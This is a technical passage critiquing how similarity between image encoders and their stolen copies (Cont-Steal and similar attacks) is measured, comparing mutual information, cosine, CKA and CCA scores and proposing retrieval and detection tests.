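Sha and colleagues computed both scores for a CIFAR-10 encoder and a Cont-Steal copy made with house numbers.

| Encoder compared with the target | Mutual information score | Cosine similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Cont-Steal copy | 0.412 | 0.393 |
| The same copy after fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Independent encoder | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The independent encoder is a weak control because it was trained on SVHN, according to Sha and colleagues, while the target was trained on CIFAR-10. A second encoder trained on CIFAR-10 might well score above 0.11.

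The score's values between 0 and 1 have no simple meaning, so the result does not show that the copy captured 41% of the target. The score can distinguish encoders only because it uses an approximation of entropy. If two encoders each give every picture in a sample of N pictures a different embedding, either embedding identifies the picture and therefore the other embedding, so their exact mutual information over the sample is log N. This applies even when one encoder is the target and the other is a random network.

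Fine-tuning the copy (training it further for a downstream task) removed almost all the measured similarity to the target. The fine-tuned copy was still derived from the target's embeddings, so a low similarity score does not rule out copying. Sha and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

Sha and colleagues' test of adversarial examples also gives weak evidence that a Cont-Steal copy resembles its target. Pictures altered to fool the copy reduced the target's accuracy to 0.203, compared with 0.246 for pictures altered to fool an unrelated network.

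### Measures that ignore rotation

Researchers who compare neural networks often use measures that ignore how each network happens to orient its embedding space. One of them is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where X and Y hold the two encoders' embeddings of the same pictures, one picture per row, after subtracting each column's average. The double bars with an F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, CKA compares two tables of similarities between pictures, one from each encoder. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional, so rotating the copy's embeddings or scaling them all by the same factor makes no difference.

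CKA can be high for a bad copy. Suppose a target's embeddings vary in two independent directions, one with 95% of the variance and the other with 5%, and only the smaller one separates cats from dogs. A copy that reproduces the larger direction and drops the smaller one has a CKA of 0.95/√(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.999, although its embeddings don't separate cats from dogs.

CKA can be low even for a copy that is just as useful as the target. If the target's embeddings vary equally in 100 independent directions and the copy stretches one of them tenfold, CKA falls to 0.20. A linear probe could undo the stretch by dividing its weights for that direction by ten.

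Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, would reverse both results, because it matches directions between two sets of embeddings and ignores how much the embeddings vary along each one. The average correlation would be 0.5 for the copy that lost the cats and dogs, and 1 for the stretched copy. In the dataset-inference paper, Dziedzic and colleagues say that such measures sometimes disagree and are very general, which is partly why they designed their own scores. None of the four groups that proposed the attacks on image encoders reports CKA or CCA for its copies. Since the two measures fail in different ways, it would make sense to report both, with a separately trained encoder for comparison.

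### Tests beyond classification

Image retrieval would test the arrangement of the embeddings without training a new classifier. A retrieval system embeds a picture and returns the stored pictures with the closest embeddings. Suppose the target gives two photographs of terriers similarities of 0.95 and 0.94 to a third, while the copy gives them 0.93 and 0.94. The nearest neighbour changes, but this probably wouldn't affect a classifier that only has to recognise dogs. Researchers could count how many of the target's ten nearest neighbours are also among the copy's ten.

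A stricter retrieval test would use the copy's embeddings to search a database of the target's embeddings. A customer who has already paid to embed a large collection with the target, and wants to use the copy from now on, would need this to work. A rotated copy could pass perfectly when the copy embeds both the queries and the database, but fail this stricter test, just as it could fail zero-shot classification.

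Object detection and segmentation test features for separate parts of the picture, which an embedding leaves out. Detection needs these features to find where each object is, and segmentation needs them to assign a class to every pixel. A ResNet computes a grid of features and averages them to produce the embedding, and an embedding service returns only the average. If a target's grid has two cells, with features (1, 0) on the left and (0, 1) on the right, the average is (0.5, 0.5). A copy with the two cells swapped returns the same embedding but puts every object on the wrong side.

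Real copies are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because convolutional layers tie each cell to a region of the picture. But the training losses never compare the cells directly, so a copy could match the target's embeddings closely and still be a much worse starting point for detection. None of the four attack papers tests detection, segmentation or retrieval.
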